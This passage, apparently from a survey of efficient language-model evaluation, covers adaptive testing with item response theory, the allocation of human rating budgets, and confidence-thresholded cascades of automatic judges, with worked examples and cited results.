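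The saving is large, but the standard error understated the actual error. At its strictest threshold, a standard error of 0.1, ATLAS needed 41 items on average. That threshold implies an average error of about 0.08 if errors follow a normal distribution, but the actual average was twice that. ATLAS allows for lucky guesses when it calibrates items, but the paper's information formula does not subtract the information lost to guessing, which may explain part of the gap. The sharpest items also tend to be less sharp on new models, as described earlier, and this may contribute. A developer should therefore run the full test on a few models to check the stopping rule.

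The benefit also depends on whether the developer wants to estimate a model's ability or the share of problems it solves. On GSM8K, ATLAS estimated ability as accurately with 70 items as random selection did with 100. But when Li, Tang and colleagues converted ATLAS's ability estimates into the share of problems solved, the average error was 3.9 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the random items.

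Between 3% and 6% of the items in the five benchmarks had negative discrimination, which can be a sign of a wrong answer key. These items are dangerous in an adaptive test because the information formula squares the discrimination a, so an item with a = −2 looks as informative as one with a = 2. Developers have to remove them before testing starts.

Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, uses the same loop but doesn't account for guessing. They calibrated six benchmarks with 102 models and tested six other models at dozens of points during training. They also estimated the models' abilities from randomly chosen items, to separate the effect of item choice from the effect of item response theory.

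| Method | Rank error, 10 items | Rank error, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, scored by ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, scored by ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Rank error is the gap between a model's rank predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Fluctuation measures how much the score jumps up and down as training proceeds. With 500 items, choosing items adaptively hardly improved the ranking but halved the fluctuation, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether recent training helped.

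Fluid Benchmarking also avoided faulty items. A test of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test of the same length, because mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination. The method works less well for a model stronger than all the calibration models, because the program cannot rank items that none of them solved.

### When choosing items saves little

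Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks. They asked how few prompts would reproduce the full ranking of ten models left out of the calibration, which was not tested in the 192-model study described earlier. The table gives the adaptive test's rank correlation with the full test at the point where it first reached 0.90, or where the researchers stopped checking if it never did. The spread is the standard deviation of the items' discriminations divided by their mean.

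| Benchmark | Spread | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 0.93 | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafety | 0.46 | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

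In theory, adaptive testing should shorten a test only modestly when all items discriminate about equally well. If every item has a discrimination of a = 1, replacing items one unit away from the test-taker's ability with perfectly matched ones raises the information per item from 0.20 to 0.25, which shortens the test by about a fifth. If most items have a = 0.5 and a few have a = 2, one matched item with a = 2 gives as much information as 16 matched items with a = 0.5, so finding the highly discriminating items shortens the test far more. AIR-Bench has only a few such items. Once the adaptive test had used them up, its advantage almost disappeared, and with 38 items the correlations were 0.94 and 0.93.

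The results fit this theory only in part, as Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge. HarmBench fits, since its items had fairly similar discriminations and random prompts did just as well as adaptively chosen ones. SimpleSafety had the most uniform discriminations, yet adaptive selection helped a lot. Many models score close to the maximum on it, so most random prompts are probably too easy to separate them, and matching difficulty matters more. SafetyBench had widely varying discriminations, but random selection did much better than adaptive selection. Only 19 models were available to calibrate its 11,435 items, so many items that seemed to discriminate well may have done so by chance. However, WMDP had equally few models for calibration and did not show the same failure.

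*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) compared adaptive tests that let discrimination vary between questions with ones that don't, using 574 past runs of a data-analysis agent at Meta on a 519-question benchmark. With 100 questions, an adaptive test based on the Rasch model estimated the full benchmark score with an average error of 2.92 percentage points, about the same as randomly chosen questions (2.94). A version with several abilities and varying discriminations reduced the error to 1.97 points. With 50 questions, the Rasch version was worse than random choice (6.46 points against 4.41).

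Meta nevertheless deployed a fixed subset that covers the whole range of difficulty. With 100 questions, its error was 2.65 points. The questions in a fixed subset can be run in parallel, and they are the same every time, so developers can see which ones a model no longer answers correctly after a change. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, says that adaptive tests lack these advantages. It adds that a test may need almost the full benchmark to separate two models of nearly equal ability.

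### Scores between right and wrong

A summary of a long report (prompt C) usually gets a graded score rather than a pass or a fail. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) extends adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1, including an automatic judge's ratings and measures of word overlap with a reference text. It models a score as normally distributed with mean μ = σ(θ − b) and variance kμ(1 − μ), where k measures how noisy the scores are. The information from a score is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/k. With k = 0.1, a typical value in the paper's data, a score on a well-matched item gives information of about 2.5, ten times as much as a right-or-wrong answer with a = 1.

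Their stopping rule is designed for ranking models. It compares neighbours in the ranking by calculating

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ((θ₁ − θ₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors. If two models have abilities of 1.0 and 0.5 and standard errors of 0.2, the probability is 0.96, just short of the 0.975 that the rule requires. The program would test one of them further, preferably the cheaper one. If the budget runs out first, it reports a tie.

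Across nine combinations of dataset and score, this method used 2% of the possible answers, and its rankings had an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.75 with the full ranking, compared with 0.62 for randomly chosen items. When it picked a winner, it was right 99% of the time, but it called 51% of pairs ties when only 26% were. It did slightly worse than random items on the dataset with the noisiest scores. The 2% excludes calibration, and the savings make up for calibration only after a developer has tested about 70 models.

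A fixed set of the most discriminating items came close to the adaptive test, at 0.71. But when Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from three companies and ranked three models from other companies, the fixed set fell to 0.63 while the adaptive test held at 0.76. On TruthfulQA, the fixed set ranked the new models in roughly reverse order.

### Safeguards from human testing

Publishers of human exams rarely choose items by the information formula alone. They also set content quotas, limit how often each item appears, and try out new items before counting them toward scores. These precautions matter for models too, especially if a model may have trained on the items.

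A content quota reserves a share of the test for each topic. Without one, a medical test could consist mostly of questions about drug doses because those discriminate best. If a model had trained on a leaked collection of dose questions, memorised answers would determine most of its score. A quota limits how much any one topic can affect the score. Li, Tang and colleagues recommend quotas, but ATLAS does not have them.

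Exposure limits stop the same items from appearing in every test. In human exams, they guard against test-takers who pass questions on to others. With models, items sent to a company's servers or published with the results could end up in the next model's training data. ATLAS picks at random from the five most informative items instead of always taking the best. Even so, two models' HellaSwag tests shared about 11% of their items, whereas two random tests of 41 items would share less than 1%. ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking also start every test with the same item.

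Exposure limits do not help if the model has already trained on the whole bank, which may have happened with any public benchmark. Suppose a model has memorised a fifth of the items at every difficulty, and all items have a = 2. The test settles at the difficulty where the model passes half of the items. At that difficulty, the model solves only 37.5% of the items it has not memorised, so its estimated ability is 0.26 too high. If it has memorised half of the bank, it passes at least half of the items at every difficulty, and the estimate climbs until no harder items are left.

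The person-fit check described earlier, which *Position* suggests for detecting memorised items, is weaker in an adaptive test because most items are close to the model's estimated level. If the model has a 50% chance of success on every item, every pattern of answers is equally likely, so none stands out as unusual. Adding a few randomly chosen items to each test would restore some of the variation in difficulty that the check relies on.

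Pretesting means mixing new, unscored items among the scored ones. It lets an exam publisher estimate the new items' difficulty and find errors in the answer key before anyone's result depends on them. It can also help detect memorisation in models, because newly written items cannot have been in the training data. If a model does much worse on the new items than its score on the old ones predicts, it may have memorised the old ones. The comparison requires some models that have not trained on the old items, because otherwise the new items will just look harder. The developer also has to keep the new items private, or models will soon have trained on them too.

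### Using the loop to save human effort

Adaptive testing can reduce human work when grading an answer takes more effort than producing it. A model can answer 1,000 medical questions like prompt D in minutes, and the program then chooses which answers a doctor grades. To reach a standard error of 0.3, the doctor would need to grade about 10 answers to well-matched questions with a = 2, or about 50 answers to questions that each give 0.20 units of information.

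Grading errors reduce this benefit. If a rater errs with probability e in either direction, the information from a well-matched item is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With e = 0.2, the item provides only 36% of the information it would with perfect grading. An item of ideal solving difficulty can therefore be a poor choice if its answers are hard to grade.

Calibration is an even bigger obstacle. If doctors grade 30 models' answers to all 1,000 questions, the developer pays for 30,000 verdicts in advance. If adaptive testing then saves 40 verdicts on each new model, the developer recovers that cost after 750 models. Adaptive testing makes sense for a test that the developer will reuse for years, or when graded answers already exist, but otherwise a random sample is cheaper.

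The same logic applies to a single answer, with raters in place of items. The developer adds raters one at a time until the verdict is sufficiently certain, instead of assigning the same number to every answer. Abraham Wald developed this kind of sequential test in the 1940s for inspecting manufactured goods.

Suppose that good and bad answers are equally common and that each rater is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. Each vote to accept then multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and each vote to reject divides them by 3. When either verdict leads by three votes, the odds that it is correct are 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. If the developer stops collecting votes at that point, an answer needs 5.6 raters on average, and 44% of answers need only three. A fixed panel would need 11 raters to be as accurate.

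The rule assigns more raters to answers they disagree on, but the confidence it gives depends on the assumption that raters are 75% accurate. The next table shows what happens if the developer always stops at a lead of three votes and the raters' true accuracy on an answer is not 75%.

| Raters' true accuracy | Average number of raters | Final verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 99.9% |
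| 75% | 5.6 | 96% |
| 60% | 8.1 | 77% |
| 40% | 8.1 | 23% |

In every row, the developer believes the verdict is 96% certain. The last row represents a persuasive wrong answer, such as a plausible but wrong dose, and more raters would only make the mistake look more certain. The developer can limit this risk by capping the number of raters and sending undecided answers to an expert, but a persuasive wrong answer may get the three-vote lead before the cap is reached.

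The starting probability also matters. If 90% of the model's answers are good, the odds start at 9 to 1, and one vote to accept raises them to 27 to 1. The developer would stop there, still 96% certain that the answer is good. But the first rater accepts a quarter of the bad answers, and all of these would pass without a second rating. When accepting a bad answer is the worse mistake, the developer should require stronger evidence to accept than to reject.

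### Informative items are not always the ones to check

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about a model's overall ability, which can be a poor guide to where a human label prevents the most harm. Suppose the model gives the right dose for a dangerous drug 99% of the time, and the one wrong answer in a hundred could kill someone. With a = 1, this question has an information value of 0.01, while a harmless word puzzle that the model solves half the time has a value of 0.25. An adaptive test would almost never choose the drug question.

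The formula also can't detect a weakness that all models share. If strong and weak models fail a question equally often, its discrimination is zero and so is its information, even if every model recommends the wrong dose half the time.

To decide which answers a person should check, a developer needs to know how likely a bad answer is, how likely it is to go unnoticed without the check, and how much damage it would do. The information formula omits the last two, and it gives the same value to a prompt the model fails 1% of the time as to one it fails 99% of the time.

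## Dividing a fixed budget of human ratings

A developer with a budget of 700 human ratings might use them to estimate a score, such as the share of a model's answers that people accept, or to produce correct labels for training. The best way to divide the ratings depends on the aim, because a rating can make the estimated score more precise without correcting a label.

### Neyman allocation

To estimate a score, the developer first sorts the prompts into groups of similar items, called strata. Suppose that a stratum contains a share W of all prompts, that its ratings have a standard deviation σ, and that the developer buys n ratings there at a cost of c each. The overall score is the average of the strata's mean ratings, weighted by W, and its variance is

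variance = Σ W²σ²/n

One more rating in a stratum lowers the variance by about W²σ²/n², or W²σ²/(n²c) per dollar. If this amount were larger in one stratum than in another, moving money to it would lower the variance further. At the best division it is therefore equal in all strata, which gives

n ∝ Wσ/√c

This is Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described the version with equal costs in 1934.

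Suppose we have 700 ratings to divide between two strata of the same size, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.2, and all ratings cost the same. The ratings then divide in the ratio 5 to 2, so the first stratum gets 500 and the second gets 200. For accept-or-reject verdicts, these standard deviations correspond to acceptance rates of 50% and about 96%.

| Division of 700 ratings | Variance | Standard error |
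|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the strata | 0.000282 | 1.68 points |
| 350 and 350 | 0.000207 | 1.44 points |
| 500 and 200 | 0.000175 | 1.32 points |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 15% compared with an even split. An even split would need about 829 ratings to be as precise. But sorting the prompts into strata already cuts the variance by 27% compared with a random sample. The extra gain from Neyman allocation shrinks quickly as the strata become more alike, and is only 6% when their acceptance rates are 50% and 90%.

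Because of the square root in the formula, a stratum whose ratings cost four times as much gets half as many of them, not a quarter as many. If the stratum with the larger deviation needs a doctor at four times the usual price, a budget that would cover 700 ordinary ratings buys about 146 ratings from the doctor and 117 from ordinary raters.

### When the spread is unknown

The developer does not know the standard deviations before collecting ratings. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which compares ways of auditing a model's answers, therefore calls this an "oracle" allocation. For repeated queries to a model, *Position* proposes using a first batch of answers to estimate each question's standard deviation, then dividing the remaining queries in proportion to the estimates.

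A small first batch of ratings can make the allocation worse than an even split. If the developer starts with five ratings per stratum, there is an 81% chance that raters accept all five answers in the stratum with a 96% acceptance rate. If they do, the estimated deviation is 0, the stratum gets no more ratings, and the developer records its acceptance rate as 100%. This makes the overall score two points too high, a larger error than the standard error of an even split. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites an analysis by Cai and Rafi that concludes more generally that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than a balanced one.

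A simple remedy is to add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each pilot. Five acceptances out of five become six out of seven, and the estimated deviation becomes 0.35. If the estimate for the other stratum is about 0.5, that stratum gets 412 ratings and this one gets 288, which still cuts the variance by 10%.

An automatic judge's scores can also guide the division. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates the spread without a pilot, using how much another model's answers vary in meaning. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) considers a judge that explains 80% of the variation in human ratings on one dimension of quality and 10% on another. Concentrating human ratings on the second dimension reduced the number needed by up to 12.9%. Applying Neyman's formula to the variation that the judge leaves unexplained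 gives a similar figure, 11%.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested how much such refinements add on real human judgements. They used three collections of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They treated the full set of human judgements as the truth and let each method use only some of them, usually a quarter. Their reference method sorts answers into ten bins by automatic score, has people rate the same share of each bin, and averages the ratings.

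The alternatives did not consistently improve on this simple method. Using the scores again to correct the final estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Unequal allocation helped more in some collections but increased the error in others where people's verdicts varied even though the judge was confident. When the researchers learned the allocation from a pilot and made it less extreme, error fell for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but in only one of eight preference settings. The 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

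The choice of comparison can make a method look better than it is. One published active sampling method beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat the ten-bin method for only four. Liu, Zou and colleagues also counted every pilot rating toward the budget. Developers should do the same, because pilot ratings cost as much as any others.

### More answers or more raters

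With a fixed number of ratings, a developer can rate many answers once or fewer answers several times. Suppose that individual ratings have a variance of 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from differences between answers and 0.10 from disagreement about the same answer. With one rating on each of 300 answers, the variance of the average rating is 0.25/300, or about 0.0008. With three ratings on each of 100 answers, it is 0.15/100 + 0.10/300, or about 0.0018, more than twice as much.

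*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern when predicting how panels of people would label emotions in three datasets. The second extra label on an item improved predictions by less than half as much as the first. In a simulation, spreading the budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 combinations of settings, and the difference was statistically significant in 14.

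A lenient or strict rater still affects the estimate when ratings are spread over answers. If seven people provide all 700 ratings and their acceptance rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, these differences add 0.05²/7, or 0.00036, to the variance. That is twice the variance that remains after Neyman allocation. With 70 people, the added variance falls to 0.00004. Hiring more raters would therefore improve the estimate far more than dividing the ratings better among prompts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across items increased the budget required for a reliable comparison. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20.

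### Comparing two models

Often the developer wants to know only which of two models people prefer. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measures the difference by the margin δ, the share of raters who prefer one model minus one half. To detect a difference with 90% probability, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer needs about

n = 2.63/δ²

judgements. If raters prefer the new model 56% of the time, n is about 731. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, 6 of the 34 pairs with at least 200 judgements had a margin of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these six was 0.072, which calls for 506 judgements.

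A cleverer division of judgements among kinds of prompt helps only if the models differ mainly on a few of them. A judgement on a kind of prompt with margin δᵢ provides information roughly proportional to δᵢ², so nᵢ judgements on each kind provide Σ nᵢδᵢ² in total. If the margin is the same everywhere, this sum is the number of judgements times δ², however the developer divides them. If the margins differ in an unknown way, it is risky to give any kind of prompt less than its share, because the whole difference might lie there. Lee proves that proportional allocation is minimax-optimal up to constant factors, meaning that no other division can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. This does not rule out a division that needs 15% fewer judgements.

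When the difference between two models is concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, Lee suggests using a few judgements to screen every kind and the rest where the margin looks largest. This worked in simulations with concentrated differences but did worse than proportional allocation when the differences were spread evenly. On real Chatbot Arena judgements, with prompts grouped into coarse types such as language, it brought no improvement on average. On MT-Bench, a fixed set of curated questions, it raised the chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, averaged over 15 pairs of models. Both figures are barely above the 5% expected when there is no difference, so even this gain has little practical value.

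Choosing different prompts can matter more than changing how judgements are divided among the same ones. For the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ranked prompts by how much two models' answers differed, measured by the probabilities the models gave to their words. Raters declared up to 54% fewer ties on the top 20% of prompts than on randomly chosen ones. But prompts selected this way exaggerate the difference that ordinary users would notice, so they are better for finding out which model is ahead than for measuring the size of its lead.

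These budgets also assume that judgements are independent. A margin of 0.05 requires 1,051 independent judgements. By Lee's calculation, it requires 1,174 if any two judgements have a correlation of 0.0001, and no number is enough if the correlation is 0.001. Lee found negligible correlation within prompts on Chatbot Arena, where nearly every judgement of a given pair of models has its own prompt. But judgements from the small team of seven raters in the earlier example would have an average correlation above 0.001.

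### Ratings of different kinds

A developer may also have to divide the budget between expensive true labels and cheap comparisons. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) considers a case where two AI models each guess the answer, and a person can either provide the true answer or say which guess is closer to it. The paper's method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), uses an initial set of true labels to predict how much each type of judgement would reduce the variance of the final estimate, then chooses the mix that minimises that variance within the budget.

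Comparisons are worth buying if they add more information to the AI guesses per unit of cost than true labels do. If a true label adds 10 units of information and a comparison adds 2, comparisons belong in the mixture when a true label costs more than five times as much as a comparison. Comparisons cannot replace true labels entirely. They show which of two guesses is closer but not how far off both are, so the variance grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

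Dong and colleagues used PCAL to estimate how politeness relates to hedging words such as "maybe" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. PCAL gave shorter confidence intervals than collecting only true labels, and the intervals still contained the true value about 90% of the time, as intended. The advantage would probably be smaller in practice because the researchers calculated the comparisons from the human scores, so none were wrong. PCAL also learned its mixture from 1,000 fully labelled requests that did not count toward the budget.

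### Ratings that correct training labels

A precise average of ratings can still be useless as a source of labels. Suppose that raters judge summaries like those for prompt C with an accuracy of 55%. If 90% of the summaries are good, raters will accept 54% of them, and if only half are good, they will accept 50%. In both cases the standard deviation is about 0.5, the maximum for accept-or-reject verdicts, so Neyman allocation gives these prompts as many ratings as possible, even though the verdicts are barely better than guesses.

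For training labels, a better measure of a rating's value is the number of label errors that it removes. Suppose that an automatic judge labels every answer and that a majority vote of human raters can replace its label. If each of three independent raters is right with probability q, the majority is wrong with probability

3q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)³

The table applies this to the four example prompts, with invented figures. For prompt B, the label says whether the whole argument is sound.

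| Prompt | Automatic judge's error | Rater accuracy | Error with one rater | Error with three raters | Errors removed by three raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: arithmetic | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 |
| B: competition problem | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.096 |
| C: summary | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.425 | −0.125 |
| D: medical question | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.104 | 0.146 |

With six ratings available, the developer should assign three each to B and D, which removes 0.242 expected errors. The automatic judge is worst on C, but using three raters there would raise the error from 0.30 to about 0.43. Assigning the six ratings to C and D, the two prompts with the highest automatic error, would therefore remove only 0.021 errors. Collecting three ratings on every prompt, twelve in all, would remove 0.136, less than the six on B and D.

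More raters would eventually help with C, but it takes 27 for their majority vote to become more accurate than the automatic judge. Raising the raters' accuracy would be more practical. At about 64% accuracy, three raters would match the judge, and higher accuracy would improve the labels.

The developer can save more ratings by counting the automatic label as one vote instead of discarding it. On B, the judge and the raters are equally accurate, so the judge and two raters are as accurate as three raters. On D, the judge and two raters have an error of 0.12. With this change, four ratings remove 0.226 errors, nearly as many as six did before. The second rater is also unnecessary whenever the first agrees with the judge, so B and D together need only about 2.7 ratings on average. On C, the judge's vote should outweigh three raters even when they all disagree with it, so buying three ratings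 would waste money without changing the label.

These calculations require estimates of the judge's error and the raters' accuracy, which can only come from answers with trusted labels. If raters are right 80% of the time, measuring their accuracy with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64 such answers. That is feasible for a category of prompts, such as questions about drug doses, but not for every prompt. In a real budget, A to D would therefore be four categories of prompts.

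### Harm, cost and shared mistakes

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. To account for harm, the developer can multiply the errors removed on each prompt by the damage one error would do. If a wrong label on D is ten times as harmful as one on B, assigning five raters to D and none to B (a weighted total of 1.92) becomes better than assigning three to each (1.56). The developer can also give a wrongly accepted answer more weight than a wrongly rejected one.

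Harm weights do not justify sending ordinary raters to C. Assigning three raters there adds errors, so a weight of ten increases the loss from 0.125 to 1.25. If mistakes on C are dangerous, that is a reason to find better raters or give the current ones better tools.

The developer then divides each weighted gain by its cost. If a rating on D costs ten times as much as one on B, the higher cost cancels a harm weight of ten.

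All these figures assume that raters make independent mistakes. Suppose instead that the three raters all give the same verdict on some share of answers, as if they were one person, and judge the rest independently.

| Share of answers with a shared verdict | Errors removed on B | Errors removed on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.146 | 0.242 |
| Half | 0.048 | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| All | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

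Shared mistakes reduce the value of the second and third raters, but not of the first. Ratings on D keep some value because even one rater is more accurate than the judge there. On B, one rater is only as accurate as the judge, so the whole benefit of ratings depends on the raters making independent mistakes. If the judge and the raters are misled by the same persuasive answers, treating the judge as one vote will also save fewer ratings.

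### From better labels to better models

Removing label errors is useful only if the trained model improves. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a language model labels the data, a second pass flags likely mistakes, and people correct the flagged labels. Ideally, the number of human labels equals the number of wrong machine labels, so that each human label corrects one error. With this budget, the trained models still fell short on all six datasets because the second pass had missed some mistakes. Adding a 10% buffer nearly closed the gap on four of them. The calculation relies on people correcting the labels properly, which is plausible for B but not for C.

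Giving the most labels to the kinds of prompt that are hardest for the model leaves fewer for the other kinds, and a small error in a difficulty estimate can shift a large part of the budget. Suppose that estimated accuracy on four kinds of prompt is 0.03, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, and that the developer allocates labels in inverse proportion to accuracy. The hardest kind then gets 85% of the labels. If its true accuracy is 0.06, it should have received 73% by the same rule. A list of what to review first is less sensitive to such errors, because the hardest kind comes first in both cases.

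Another approach is to choose which answers raters compare. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) proposes Swiss InfoGain, which works like a Swiss chess tournament. After each round, it pairs answers for which p(1 − p) is largest, where p is the estimated chance that the first answer wins. As in adaptive testing, this favours close matches.

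In a simulation of 100 items with known values, Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The usual method, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to random pairs, needed more than 17,500 to get a better result. The exact reduction is uncertain, because in another experiment in the same paper Swiss InfoGain used only about 550 comparisons. The raters were also simulated, so they didn't tire, and they made mistakes mainly on pairs of similar value, where mistakes do little harm. Swiss InfoGain also needs the ratings from each round to choose the next pairs, whereas a developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

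The most informative pairs for ranking answers may not be the best for training a model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) looks for pairs with a large gap in quality, because a model learns little when the rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one. It needs two annotations per prompt instead of one per candidate answer, and its pairs closely resemble those selected by annotating every candidate.

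Researchers disagree about whether active selection improves training at all. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a new selection method consistently beat the alternatives at training reward models to predict human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. Oh, Lee and colleagues instead examined the trained language models in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using new answers from the model at each step. Active selection chose the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers that it rated furthest apart. The resulting models won about as many comparisons as those trained on random pairs.

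Active selection sometimes made training more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, with an average loss of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks under one judge. Active selection avoided this damage, but each training cycle took about 20 times as long. The labels in this experiment came from a model, and the extra computing time would matter less if they came from paid people. But active selection did not clearly win more often with the same number of labels, which is also evidence against expecting it to save many human ratings.

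## Deciding which labels go to an automatic judge, a rater or an expert

The error-reduction rule in the previous section applies to whole categories of prompts. But a category of medical questions may include some answers that an automatic judge scores correctly and others that need a doctor. With routing, the developer chooses case by case whether a label comes from an automatic judge, an ordinary rater or an expert. The most common method is confidence routing, in which a judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence score. The developer accepts the verdict if the score is above a threshold, and otherwise sends the case to a stronger judge or a person.

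Confidence scores can be inaccurate, so a developer who wants 90% accuracy can't simply set the threshold at 0.9. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tried this with GPT-4 on TL;DR, a collection of posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. GPT-4's confidence scores were too high, and the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement with people in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

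### A threshold with a guarantee

Jung and colleagues instead use a set of human-labelled cases, the calibration set, to choose the threshold λ. The developer first picks α, the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, and δ, the acceptable risk that the method misses this target. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

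The confidence score comes from "simulated annotators". The judge sees five examples of one person's choices and predicts that person's choice on the new case. The method repeats this with examples from four other people and averages the probabilities, so the score is low when the simulated people disagree. On a set of chatbot requests, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 0.217 to 0.095. Using examples with random labels instead cut it to 0.113, so most of the gain on these requests seems to come from varying the prompt rather than from imitating particular people.

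To set the threshold, the developer starts with the highest candidate and works down. At each candidate, they count the disagreements among the calibration cases above it and calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The table shows an invented example with α and δ both at 0.10.

| Threshold | Cases above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 3% | 6.6% |
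| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6% | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 27 | 9% | 11.5% |

The developer chooses 0.90. A true disagreement rate above 10% could easily produce only 27 disagreements in 300 cases, so an observed rate of 9% doesn't establish that the true rate is below 10%. When Jung and colleagues relied on the observed rate alone, GPT-4's verdicts on TL;DR met the target in fewer than half of the splits.

The last part is a cascade of judges that starts with a small model, Mistral-7B. GPT-3.5 gets the cases on which Mistral's confidence is too low, and GPT-4 gets what remains. Each judge has its own threshold, set on the calibration cases that the earlier judges left undecided. With 500 calibration cases, the cascade met a 90% target on TL;DR in 90.8% of splits. On Chatbot Arena, it met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits.

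The cascade gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the TL;DR pairs and 63.2% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. A developer who needs a label for every pair would have to send the rest to people. For Chatbot Arena, that is about 368,000 of every million pairs. The pairs the cascade left undecided are also harder for people. In a sample that several raters judged, an average of 82% of raters chose the majority answer on these pairs, compared with 90% on the others.

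A cheaper cascade can mean more work for people. With an 80% target on Chatbot Arena, a cascade ending in GPT-4 decided 77.6% of the pairs and cost 21.5% as much as using GPT-4 for everything. A cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much but decided 68.3%, which would leave people another 93,000 pairs per million to label.

Later methods try to improve automatic judging before calling on people. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate confidence estimator, which met the target more reliably than simulated annotators on four datasets. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a second kind of automatic evaluation to uncertain cases before leaving them undecided. This decided more cases than a single evaluation, and the observed error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested.

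### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers all accepted cases together, not each kind of case. If questions about drug doses make up 5% of the accepted cases, the judge could be wrong on every one of them and still reach 90% agreement overall.

It also guarantees agreement with the majority of raters, not correctness. If the majority is right on 80% of the accepted cases, a judge that agrees with it 90% of the time could be right on anywhere from 70% to 90% of them. A judge that accepts the same convincing but wrong doses as the raters would easily pass calibration.

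The method's main assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a case where they differ by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met each target in more than 90% of splits, although with the 85% target it decided only 55.4% of the pairs. The test was fairly mild because all the prompts came from the same website.

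The method needs higher confidence to mean less disagreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when a judge picks the best of many answers instead of the better of two. They compared agreement at different confidence thresholds and counted how often it was lower at the higher threshold, which would happen about 50% of the time if confidence were useless. For one large judge on TL;DR, the figure rose from 14% with five candidates to 34% with 20. To fix this, they have the judge first pick a shortlist that very probably contains the human favourite, then choose from it only if its confidence is high enough. This reduced the figure to 4% or less in both stages, but the method still assumes that new cases resemble the old ones.

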